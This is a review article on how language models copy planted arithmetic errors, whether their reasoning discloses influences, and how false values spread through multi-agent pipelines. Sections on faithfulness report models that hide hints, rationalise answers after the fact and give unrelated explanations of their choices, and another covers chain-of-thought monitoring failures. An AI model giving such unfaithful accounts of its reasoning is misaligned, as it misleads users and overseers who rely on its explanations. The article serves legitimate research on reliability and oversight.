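Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, such as words, parts of words or digits, and passes the activations for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and *feed-forward* components, which then transform the activations at each position separately. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and adds in information from that token in proportion to its weight. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) cites earlier work that locates the calculation of sums mainly in the last feed-forward components.

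Suppose the input contains "17 × 24 = 398" and the model must write the number of pens. An attention head that puts most of its weight on 398 carries that number forward and raises its score as the next token. One well-known type, the *induction head*, finds an earlier passage that matches the current one and raises the score of the token that followed it. If "17 × 24 =" appears a second time, such a head raises the score of 398.

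Other components may raise the score of 408. The model adds up the contributions to each token's score and converts the scores into probabilities. If copying adds 5 to the score of 398, calculation adds 3 to the score of 408 and everything else is equal, 398 is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as 408. Without the copying contribution, 408 would be more likely. Real components interact, so their contributions don't separate this neatly.

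Copying is usually useful. A model that has correctly worked out 408 must copy it into the next line to multiply it by 3, and must copy its last result to state the final answer.

### The number before the answer marker

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied how small instruct models arrive at that final answer. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and the problems were 500 school word problems from GSM8K, whose solutions end with the marker "####" and the answer. When the models wrote their own solutions, their answer matched the last number before the marker in 96–97% of cases. Among wrong answers, the match was 94.5% for Qwen, 95.7% for Llama and 90.5% for Gemma. (The abstract's "95–96%" leaves out Gemma.)

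Liu argues that a model calculating its answer would spread its mistakes over other numbers in the solution. But a model could also produce the same match by miscalculating its last step, writing down the result and repeating it as its answer. Liu's experiments that changed the solution provide stronger evidence.

For these, Liu used *prefix completion*. A program places a solution at the start of the model's own turn, adds the marker and lets the model write only the answer. The table shows how often the models answered correctly on problems they had solved by themselves. The sets of problems differ slightly between rows.

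| Solution before the marker | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Earlier numbers wrong, right answer kept | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Earlier numbers right, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Earlier numbers right, text cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

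Wrong numbers in the earlier steps made almost no difference as long as the solution still contained the right answer. When Liu replaced the right answer with a wrong number, Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number more than 90% of the time and Gemma did so 57% of the time. Gemma's figures are harder to interpret because it often failed even with an unchanged solution, apparently due to a problem with the format.

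Qwen's results with correct earlier steps are the clearest sign that copying competes with calculation. Qwen was right 40% of the time when the text stopped before the answer, but only 8% when a wrong number was in the answer's place. The wrong number therefore kept Qwen from finishing calculations it could otherwise finish. In about three-quarters of the cut-off solutions, a single operation on the visible numbers would have given the answer. Liu leaves open whether copying suppresses the calculation or outweighs it.

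Models copy the last number most often when the wording presents it as an answer. Liu also kept the right answer in the text and added a wrong number after it. Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number in 89% and 88% of cases when the added text said "the answer is X", in 45% and 26% when the number stood alone, and in 21% and 34% when it followed the word "Note". Garcia found that position also matters. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last step of a solution, and 2% of the time when it was in a header above the question.

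To find the components responsible for copying, Liu switched off the attention heads that gave the most weight to the answer in the solution. Switching off the top five lowered Llama's accuracy from 99% to 79%, whereas switching off five random heads had no effect. None of the 21 resulting wrong answers was a copy of the number in the text, and 14 were two or three times the right answer. Llama seems to depend on a few heads for much of its copying. In Qwen, switching off the top five made no difference, and accuracy fell by almost half only when Liu switched off 17. There is therefore no standard "copying head" that a developer could remove from every model.

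The base versions of these models also copied the final number, so instruction tuning did not create this behavior, although it strengthened the copying in Gemma. The copying in base models fits the earlier evidence that models copy errors partly because they continue coherent text.

Prefix completion gives the model no room to recalculate, because the next thing it writes must be the answer. It also tests only how the model reads off a final result. A model that receives "398 pens" still has to work out the revenue and the profit, and none of Liu's conditions stops at a wrong intermediate value and lets the model continue.

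### A correct sum the model doesn't write

Sun and colleagues looked for the correct result in a model's activations when its output was wrong. They gave the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 652 + 185 and recorded the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the result. They trained *probes*, small programs that predict a property of the text or the answer from the activations alone.

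The probes predicted only the hundreds digit, where most of the model's errors occurred. One set predicted the digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the digit of the true sum. Both sets were more than 90% accurate in the last layers, on a dataset in which half the model's answers were wrong. The simplest kind of probe, which fits the digits to a straight line, failed. A probe that arranges the ten digits around a circle did about as well as much more complex ones.

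If the two predictions disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Error detectors based on this comparison, or trained directly to recognize mistakes, were mostly more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on bare additions were still about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems that needed only addition.

A high-scoring probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the correct digit, but not that the model has a finished answer that it fails to write. The activations also contain the two numbers to be added, so the probe might have learned to add them itself. Sun and colleagues tested this and found that they could read the two numbers from an early layer, but could predict the sum well only from much later ones. This makes it less likely that the probe does all of the addition. They suggest that the probes probably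 refine partial, noisy information about the result.

Partial information would make sense if the model gets most of an addition right but one part wrong. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes wrong digits mainly to wrong carries, assuming that the model usually adds the digits in each column correctly.

A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Tsui did with conversational roles. Sun and colleagues instead used the detectors to correct the model through prompts. When a detector flagged a step in a word problem, they told the model that the step looked wrong and had it redo the calculation. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. With the best prompts, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the right ones unchanged.

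The model in this study made the errors itself. A model that instead reads "17 × 24 = 398" may never attempt the multiplication, so its activations might contain nothing about the correct answer, 408. Probing a receiver as it reads a planted error would show whether it computes the correct value but copies the wrong one, or never computes the correct value.

### False results in a chain of reasoning

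Reasoning models have more room to recalculate, but they can still adopt a false result that follows correct steps. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took reasoning text by DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the final results of calculations. In one multiplication, they changed one digit of the product, from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. They then gave the text to R1 and four other reasoning models as the model's "previous thought". R1 adopted the false product, although it had solved the problem correctly before. Cui and colleagues call this *compromising thought*.

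The score runs from 0.5, when the model adopts none of the changed digits, to 1, when it adopts all of them. With one changed digit, an average score of *a* means that the model adopted the digit in a share 2*a* − 1 of cases, unless some answers received the special score of 2 for confused output. If none did, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the changed digit in every word problem, OpenAI's o1 in a third of them and o3-mini in none. When the models were told that the text contained errors and that they should ignore it, R1 still adopted the digit in two-thirds of cases, and Kimi and Doubao always did. The rate for o3-mini rose from zero to half. There were only six problems, so the differences between models mean little.

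In the separate tests on long additions and multiplications, the models generally copied wrong answers less often when more digits were wrong. A single changed digit in a 15-digit product is hard to notice without redoing the multiplication. The study measures only outputs, so it can't show whether the models calculated the right product internally and then discarded it.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite behaviour with much easier errors. The researchers inserted a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 8 to 32 billion parameters. These models may set out the solution again in the final answer. In 55–78% of the school word problems, the R1 distillations ended their reasoning with a wrong result but gave the right final answer. They openly corrected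 the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 43% of cases, and in another 20% it gave the right final answer despite a wrong result in its reasoning.

Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. The model might instead ignore its reasoning and solve the problem again. To test this, they hid the question in one experiment and required the answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. Some silent recoveries still occurred, but the model might have recalculated from numbers in the reasoning text without detecting an error.

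They also compared activations during the final answer, with and without an inserted error, and called the average difference the *critique vector*. When they converted this vector into scores for words, the highest-scoring words included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy after an inserted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The vector therefore affects recovery, whereas the probes for addition errors could not show that the information they read does. On ordinary tests without inserted errors, adding the vector changed the four models' accuracy by between −1 and +7 percentage points.

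The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report a recovery rate of at most 1.9% of all problems. Among problems where the reasoning ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right 0–11% of the time, depending on the model and test. Almost any model can detect a simple planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6, but a model is likely to repeat a mistake it made itself. Recovery from simple planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would recover from errors passed on by a similar model.

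### Copying or misunderstanding?

An agent that repeats an error may have failed to understand that it was one. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated this possibility from copying in six instruct models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The errors were failed tool calls, such as a call with a missing argument. Normally, a program adds the failed call and its error message to the transcript and asks the agent to continue. Gumaan measured the probability that the model would write exactly the same call again, and split the change into two terms:

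- **Copying term** = log probability after the call and a neutral reply − log probability before the call
- **Meaning term** = log probability after the call and an error message − log probability after the call and a neutral reply

The neutral reply acknowledged the call but did not indicate whether it had worked. The two terms add up to the total effect of recording the failure. If the models understood the error message and acted on it, the meaning term would be strongly negative.

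The total was positive for all six models, so recording a failure made the failed call more likely. The average rise in log probability was 17.4 nats, of which copying accounted for 14.5, or 83%. Per token, this multiplies the probability by about 2.8. The meaning term was also slightly positive, perhaps because an error message often repeats parts of the call. In a second set of tests on repairing programs, the error message made the faulty program slightly less likely, but the copying term was far larger.

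The models, then, were not simply unable to read error messages. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, whereas telling the models not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference. But a higher probability doesn't always change what a model writes. When the models always chose the most probable token, the smallest one repeated the failed call in 43% of cases, and two of the six never did.

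A planted error in a worked solution usually comes with no error message, so only copying and the model's own calculation affect the value it writes. Gumaan's results suggest that even a label saying "this is wrong" might not offset the effect of having the wrong value in the text. That would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS-20B did not improve when they labelled its draft as incorrect. However, Gumaan's results concern tool calls, which are strings to reproduce, while a draft also contains a plan that the model may follow.

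### Larger models and other agents' messages

Larger models copy a stated answer less. When Garcia put a wrong answer line after correct steps, the 14-billion-parameter models Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B followed it in 30% and 48% of cases, less often than most of the smaller models but far more often than Qwen2.5-32B. Gumaan's copying term also shrank with size across the three SmolLM2 models, the only family in the study with more than two sizes. A line fitted to the total effect in all six models reaches zero at between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which model is left out, so Gumaan rejects it as a forecast.

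A model can reject a wrong number more easily when the right one is also in the text. In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B copied an added wrong number in only 9.5% of cases if the right answer came before it. But when every number in the solution was wrong, its accuracy was 1%. The larger model was better at choosing between two numbers, but it still needed the right one to be in the text, and a solution that carries 398 through to 994 doesn't include it.

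Large models can do better when they have room to write out the calculation. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually reached the right answer after one wrong equation. Their resistance to such errors may depend on how easily they can redo the calculation, which would explain why R1, a very large model, missed one digit in a long product. This explanation is a guess, because the studies of attention heads and activations don't cover models of that size.

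The evidence also extends only partly beyond arithmetic. Garcia found that models followed wrong answer lines in 76% of 150 everyday reasoning questions with answers in words. In Liu's logic puzzles, however, step order mattered much more than in the word problems, which suggests that the small models used more than the last item in the text.

The main uncertainty in applying these findings to messages between agents is whether the role label matters. Liu placed solutions in the model's own turn, Phan and colleagues put errors in the model's own reasoning, and Gumaan recorded failed calls as the model's own. Cui and colleagues gave four models text written by R1, but described it as the models' own previous thought. Garcia found that Qwen2.5-3B followed wrong answer lines about as often after its own solutions (69%) as after supplied ones (63%), so who wrote a solution may matter little by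 itself.

Attention heads can copy a number from anywhere in the input, including another agent's message. But the role label on a message can change how strongly the model relies on that number, and Tsui's steering experiment showed that how the model represents the role affects error correction. Copy rates from a model's own turn therefore may not hold for a user message or a tool result.

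## Why does the final answer show no sign of the copied error?

A copied error doesn't show in the final answer because every step after it can be correct. The answer also doesn't record where its values came from, and a model usually explains a value only after adopting it. Readers can infer little from the absence of a warning, since models that recalculate a value correctly often give no warning either.

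### Correct steps from a wrong value

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm long. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may copy this line in place of its own last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the line in the prompt.

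If the model shows the sum, a reader can still catch the mistake. But suppose the model passes only "perimeter: 32 cm" to a second agent, which works out the cost of edging. Every remaining step can then be correct, as in the pen example. Even a reader who had the side lengths and found the error couldn't tell from the number 32 whether the first model had copied the error, added wrongly or used a different triangle.

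A correct final answer can hide errors too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 reasoning texts that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error concerned a side remark, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two texts lacked a valid argument for their answer. None of the 24 errors was visible from the answer, so giving a monitor the correct answer did not help it find them. Most of these errors would be harmless to someone who wanted only the conclusion, but a downstream agent might use a wrong intermediate value for something else.

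### How rewriting hides a false figure

*The Hallucination Snowball* measures how hard false figures are to spot as agents rewrite them. Its pipeline used GPT-4o-mini as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer to answer 140 questions based on company filings. After the researcher extracted the figures, a program falsified two or three per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. The other three agents did not see the filings. The analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer produced a report of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checked the report for internal consistency.

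Two detectors examined the output of every stage. A GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious claims without access to the true figures, and a program compared the numbers with the reference material and the researcher's original output.

| Output examined | Caught by GPT-4o judge | Caught by comparison program | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
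| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final output, 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%) escaped both detectors. (The paper's text describes every false figure as detectable at the first stage, but its table gives 97.7%.)

In the example of Boeing's cost of goods sold, rewriting removes the cues. The researcher gives a figure of $71.2 billion, which anyone with the filing can see should be $63.1 billion. The analyst turns the false figure into an 8.3% rise on the previous year, which a reader can check only with the figures for both years. If the analyst's arithmetic is right, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion (71.2 ÷ 1.083), so the true figure would mean a fall of about 4%. The writer then attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, which makes it more believable. The reviewer has no filings and approves the report as sound.

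Some false figures were plausible enough to be hard to spot even before any rewriting. Four other models judged the researcher's output and caught between 51% and 87% of the false figures. They caught a larger share of the false percentages (71–98%) than of the false dollar amounts (49–86%), since a percentage that is off by several points is more likely to look absurd.

These errors were factual claims, not calculations. A model that receives a wrong product can multiply the two numbers again if it still has them, but no model could calculate what Boeing had spent from the researcher's message. The detection rates therefore don't show how well a judge would find a wrong step in a worked solution.

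Some of the decline may also have a harmless cause. In a second pipeline, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and run without checks, only 60.7% of the false figures were still in the final report. If figures also dropped out of the first pipeline, a detector may have missed some of them because they were no longer there. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the GPT-4o judge, so some of its catches may come from a tendency to flag text whether or not it contains an error.

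The second pipeline was also run with a program that compared the figures with reference values after every handoff and passed corrections downstream. This left 16.2% of the false figures in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the program checked only the finished report. The comparison favours early checks by design, because the check at the end could report a false figure but not correct it. The paper's estimate that 89.3% of false figures escape the last check is also misleading, because it counts all 346 even though the earlier checks had left only about a quarter of them in the text.

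### Explanations written afterwards

A language model generates text in order, so everything after a wrong value can depend on it, including the explanation. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term *post-hoc reasoning* for steps that a model constructs to justify an answer it has already chosen. These steps may look like a test of the value even though the model never evaluated whether to reject it.

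Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. Barez and colleagues divide this into several conditions. Changing a stated step should be able to change the answer, the answer must really depend on the stated steps, and the reasoning must include every critical cause of the answer. A model that copies the 32 from the prompt and presents it as its own sum fails at least the third condition. The fourth condition, that the reasoning be valid, is less strict, because an accurate account of a bad argument is still faithful.

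Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it led to 4. A reader would have taken the derivation as independent support for the hint.

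Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably help. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted into the model's reasoning a sentence that gave a reason to leave out an expected name, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The insertion reduced the share of lists that included the expected item from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

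The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models gave the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases when it was plausible, and in 1% to 18% when it was extreme, such as hatred of humans. Otherwise they usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as a wish to cover different fields. These rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question in every run with an inserted reason, including some where the list did contain the item. Because a list of great scientists has no right answer, the experiment shows how models explain a choice but not how they explain a number.

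More specific questions may get better answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models mentioned a user's suggestion in their reasoning in 43.6% of cases, but when asked, they confirmed having seen it in 89.1%. However, a model can see a suggestion without relying on it, and a reader who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

### What silence can mean

Suppose a model receives 100 worked solutions, 90 correct and 10 with an error. It uses the correct ones without comment. Of the 10 flawed ones, it flags three, recomputes three without mentioning the error, and copies the error from the other four without a warning. The reader gets 97 answers with no warning, and nothing in them distinguishes the four wrong answers from the 93 correct ones.

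In an early study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B and let each model continue its own solution. People then sorted the recoveries by hand, separating those in which the model identified the error from those in which it reached the right answer without identifying it.

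All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 flagged the mistake more often and recovered silently less often. For the other two models, most or all of the additional recoveries were silent. An obvious error can therefore make a model more accurate without making it more likely to flag the error. GPT-4 recovered least often when the wrong value appeared twice, as it does when a later step in the solution has already used it. The three models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but later studies still need to separate silent recoveries from flagged ones.

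Silent recovery may be rarer when no one has planted the error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for silent corrections that found none except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. This agrees with Phan and colleagues' finding that reasoning models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Barez and colleagues, however, describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct 13 in the next step without comment, and they call such errors frequent in mathematics problems.

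### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers usually test disclosure by adding a *hint* to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Inference-Time-Compute* (2025) compared two reasoning models with six instruct models. For three of the hints, the table shows how often each model's reasoning named the hint as an important factor.

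| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | Best instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 52% | 47% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| An answer inserted in the model's own turn | 10% | 1% | 0% |

The result in the first row is the best known, and it suggested that reasoning models disclosed what influenced them much more often. But the other two hints are closer to a worked solution, and even the reasoning models seldom mentioned them. Both reasoning models are now almost two years old.

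Tests from 2026 cover more models and find large differences between them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed their answer, the models disclosed it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model, and larger models did not clearly disclose hints more often. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key but only 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

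These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. For Qwen3.5-27B, one method of judging disclosure gave 68% and another gave 99%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's original version of the test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and changes to the model may explain the gap.

A hint disclosed in the reasoning is often left out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used the same data to compare the reasoning with the answer text in 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

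| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers, although its reasoning did in 93% of those cases. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mentioned the hint while its answer omitted it in only about a fifth of cases. These shares are approximate, because Young searched for words such as "source" and "pattern", which can occur for other reasons, and the search would miss a paraphrase. They still suggest that a pipeline that passes on only the answer would lose most mentions of the hint.

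#### Hints that need a calculation

A model may be more open about using a hint when it has to work to use it. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested this with 11 models on questions they could usually answer without a hint. Simple hints stated the wrong answer, while complex hints required the model to calculate it, for example by converting letters to numbers and adding them.

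When given a simple hint, the models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than they chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints it was at most 5 points, and models that followed a complex hint generally decoded it openly in their reasoning. Dhoot cautions that the models may have ignored complex hints because they couldn't decode them or weren't disposed to.

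A copied intermediate value is more like a simple hint, since a model can use it without any calculation. The multiplication and subtraction that follow do require calculation, so a model is likely to write them out. This would explain why a solution can show every later step in detail but not show where the model copied the wrong value.

#### Influence through a tool

Models seem to leave information from a tool unmentioned more often than information from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models signs of a user's preferences, such as their political views, placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. They counted the answers that followed the preference even though the reasoning never stated a decision to do so. For every model, these answers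 made up a larger share of the total when the text was in the tool result, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Telling models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because they acknowledged preferences in the user's message less often. Asking for sources is therefore an unreliable way to expose influence. The experiment compares two positions that matter in a handoff, but it tests whether models adapt an answer to someone's politics, which is quite different from using their arithmetic.

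#### How far hints resemble worked solutions

In both hint tests and copying, text in the input changes the answer, and the reader may not learn of it. But a hint usually gives the final answer, while a worked solution may supply only a value that the model still has to use. A hint can also look like an attempt to mislead or a shortcut the model shouldn't take. When a user asks a model to continue a solution, the task requires using its values, so the model may not mention doing so.

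Disclosure is also a lower standard than flagging. A model that writes "the supplied solution gives 398 pens" has disclosed its source, but it may not have checked the number. The percentages from hint tests therefore don't measure how often models flag errors in worked solutions. Yang and colleagues found a 4.2% warning rate with corrupted tools, which is a closer comparison.

### Can human readers find the error?

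People can often find a planted error when they see the steps and know to look for one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants reasoning texts by GPT-5 in six formats. Some texts contained a single wrong calculation or false premise. The participants had to choose the step with the error or say there was none.

| Format | Found the planted error | Reported an error in a correct text |
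|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Solution chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by solution | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Readers did best with plain steps, but more of them preferred the format with a plan (26% versus 22%). The largest group said the series of smaller questions made errors easiest to locate, but that format also caused the most false alarms. A format that looks well organized may therefore make readers more confident than they should be.

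The differences between formats are uncertain. Each participant judged the six formats on one problem in this part of the study, so each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and faulty texts. The factual questions had planted errors in only two of the formats, so the comparison is uneven. The participants came from university classes, and the texts were short, averaging about four steps.

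Errors were also easier to find in the study than in ordinary use. Lim and colleagues asked people to look for errors and showed them the problem and the steps. A user who receives a finished report usually isn't asked to look for errors and may not see the steps. The 95.5% is better read as what an attentive reader can do with a complete solution than as the chance that someone will notice a copied error.

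### What would make copying visible?

A reader can see that a model has copied a value only if the output includes the value's source and whether the model recalculated it. To check the value, the reader also needs the original quantities. In the triangle example, the second agent could write: "Perimeter 32 cm, supplied by the first agent, not recalculated; sides 5, 12 and 13 cm." This note wouldn't flag the 32 as wrong, but it would disclose that the value was copied and let the reader find the error by adding the sides.

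If the agent did recalculate, the output should include the agent's result and any disagreement with the supplied one. A statement that the value "has been verified" adds little on its own, because a model can write it without doing the calculation. The program that runs the pipeline can keep a more reliable record by storing which message each value came from and, if the agent uses a calculator, logging the numbers entered and the result.

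*The Hallucination Snowball* proposes passing values between agents in labelled fields with citations, so that they don't get lost in prose, but does not test this. Such a record would make it easy to trace the $71.2 billion back to the researcher. It would show that the figure is false only if it also cited the place in Boeing's filing that gives $63.1 billion.

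## What happens when the error passes through several agents?

Adding agents creates more chances to catch an error, but only if the later agents can check the value and don't all share the same weaknesses. In many experiments, they lacked the information to check it or had the information but didn't use it. When later agents couldn't see the original problem, an error in the first message usually made the final answer wrong. In some teams, agents repeated a false claim until all of them relied on it.

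### Three chances to catch one error

Suppose that each agent in a chain corrects a wrong value with probability *q*, independently of the others. The error then gets past *k* downstream agents with this probability:

survival = (1 − q)^k

If each of three agents independently has a probability q = 0.2 of stopping an error, the error gets past all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so three weak checkers would stop almost half of all errors.

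However, copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. If all three agents catch the same 20% of errors, the second and third correct nothing that the first missed, and survival stays at 0.8.

Missing information is a bigger problem. An agent that receives only "398 pens in stock" can't redo the multiplication, so its q is close to 0 and the error remains however long the chain is.

The formula also leaves out the correct answers that agents spoil. If each of three agents spoils 5% of the correct answers it receives, only 0.95³, or about 86%, get through all three unspoiled. A longer chain improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

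### Pipelines that hide the problem

In September 2026, Bu and colleagues measured how much it matters whether later agents can see the original problem. They define *re-derivability* as the extent to which an agent can rebuild what it needs from that problem. They ran a four-agent pipeline on four open instruct models with thinking turned off, using 120 word problems with large numbers. The first agent's output contained the planted false step and forced answer line.

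In one version, each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. In another, all three later agents also saw the problem. *Retained accuracy* is a pipeline's accuracy with the planted error divided by its accuracy without it.

| Model | Problem hidden: no error | Problem hidden: planted error | Retained | Problem shown: no error | Problem shown: planted error | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
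| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 0.368 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 0.289 | 80.8% | 57.5% | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 0.230 | 82.5% | 58.3% | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.667 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 0.957 |

With the problem hidden, the error made the first three models lose between 63% and 77% of their right answers. Showing the problem reduced the loss to about 30%. It helped Phi-4 only when there was an error. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points with the error and 30 without it, so much of its improvement came from undoing the harm of hiding the problem.

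Llama solved 52% of the problems in a single call, but only 24 of the 120 (20%) when the work was split between agents with no planted error. The planted error reduced that to 16, a difference that may be due to chance. Llama looks like the most robust model, but splitting the work lowered its accuracy far more than the error did.

#### Is it the problem or just more text?

Adding the problem also makes the prompt longer, which might itself change the results. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks. They divided each result by the accuracy of the error-free pipeline with the full problem. For Qwen3-14B, this ratio was 0.221 with every word blanked, 0.433 with half of the words visible and 0.692 with all of them visible. The other models also improved as more words became visible. For Phi-4, the fully blanked prompt was slightly longer than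 the readable one and still gave worse results, so the improvement came from the problem's content.

Most of the gain came from showing the problem to the agent that directly received the faulty message. This raised Qwen3-14B's retained accuracy from 0.368 to 0.762 and added about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used about 918 per problem. Bu and colleagues conclude that showing the problem to the other two agents "buys nothing", but this is true only of retained accuracy, the ratio of accuracy with the error to accuracy without it. Showing the problem to a second agent raised accuracy with the error from 53% to 60%. The ratio fell because accuracy without the error rose even more.

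#### Why the loss doesn't disappear

Even when the agents could see the problem, they lost about three in ten of the answers they would otherwise have got right. For Phi-4, the faulty message itself seems to have caused the loss. Phi-4 solved 58.3% of the problems with that message. When Bu and colleagues replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, Phi-4 solved 82.5%, the same as in its error-free pipeline.

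By contrast, the faulty message harmed Qwen3-14B less than the long filler did. The model solved 60% with the faulty message and 41% with the filler. The prompt may also have lowered the models' accuracy, because the agents were still told that they did not have the original problem even when the prompt included it.

Re-derivability explains less on some other tasks. On grid navigation, where the model has to keep track of a position, Qwen3-14B was always right without the error. With the error, it retained 2.5% of its accuracy when the problem was hidden and only 22.5% when the problem was shown. On true-or-false expressions, it retained nearly all of its accuracy whether or not the problem was shown, partly because the planted error was weaker on tasks without numbers.

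#### Inspectors and message histories

A common safeguard is to add an agent that inspects the others' work. Bu and colleagues tested two inspectors, only one of which could see the problem. With the planted error, the pipeline with that inspector was 36 to 61 points more accurate, depending on the model. In the two Qwen pipelines, the inspector that couldn't see the problem didn't change any problem's outcome, which corresponds to a q of 0 in the survival formula.

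The uninformed inspector also did harm, perhaps by rewriting work it couldn't check. In pipelines without a planted error, it lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama.

Hiding everything but the last message is stricter than the default in common agent frameworks, so Bu and colleagues also ran a version in which each agent received all earlier outputs but not the problem. When the agents also saw the problem, this history made no detectable difference for three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. Showing the problem still raised accuracy for all four models when agents had the history. The history can't replace the problem when the error is in the first message, because every later agent receives the error again.

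#### Is the pipeline worth having?

Even without a planted error, Qwen3-14B and Llama did much worse in the four-agent pipeline with the problem hidden than in one direct call. Qwen3-8B also lost 13 points. Phi-4's pipeline scored 6 points higher than its direct call, a difference that may be due to chance.

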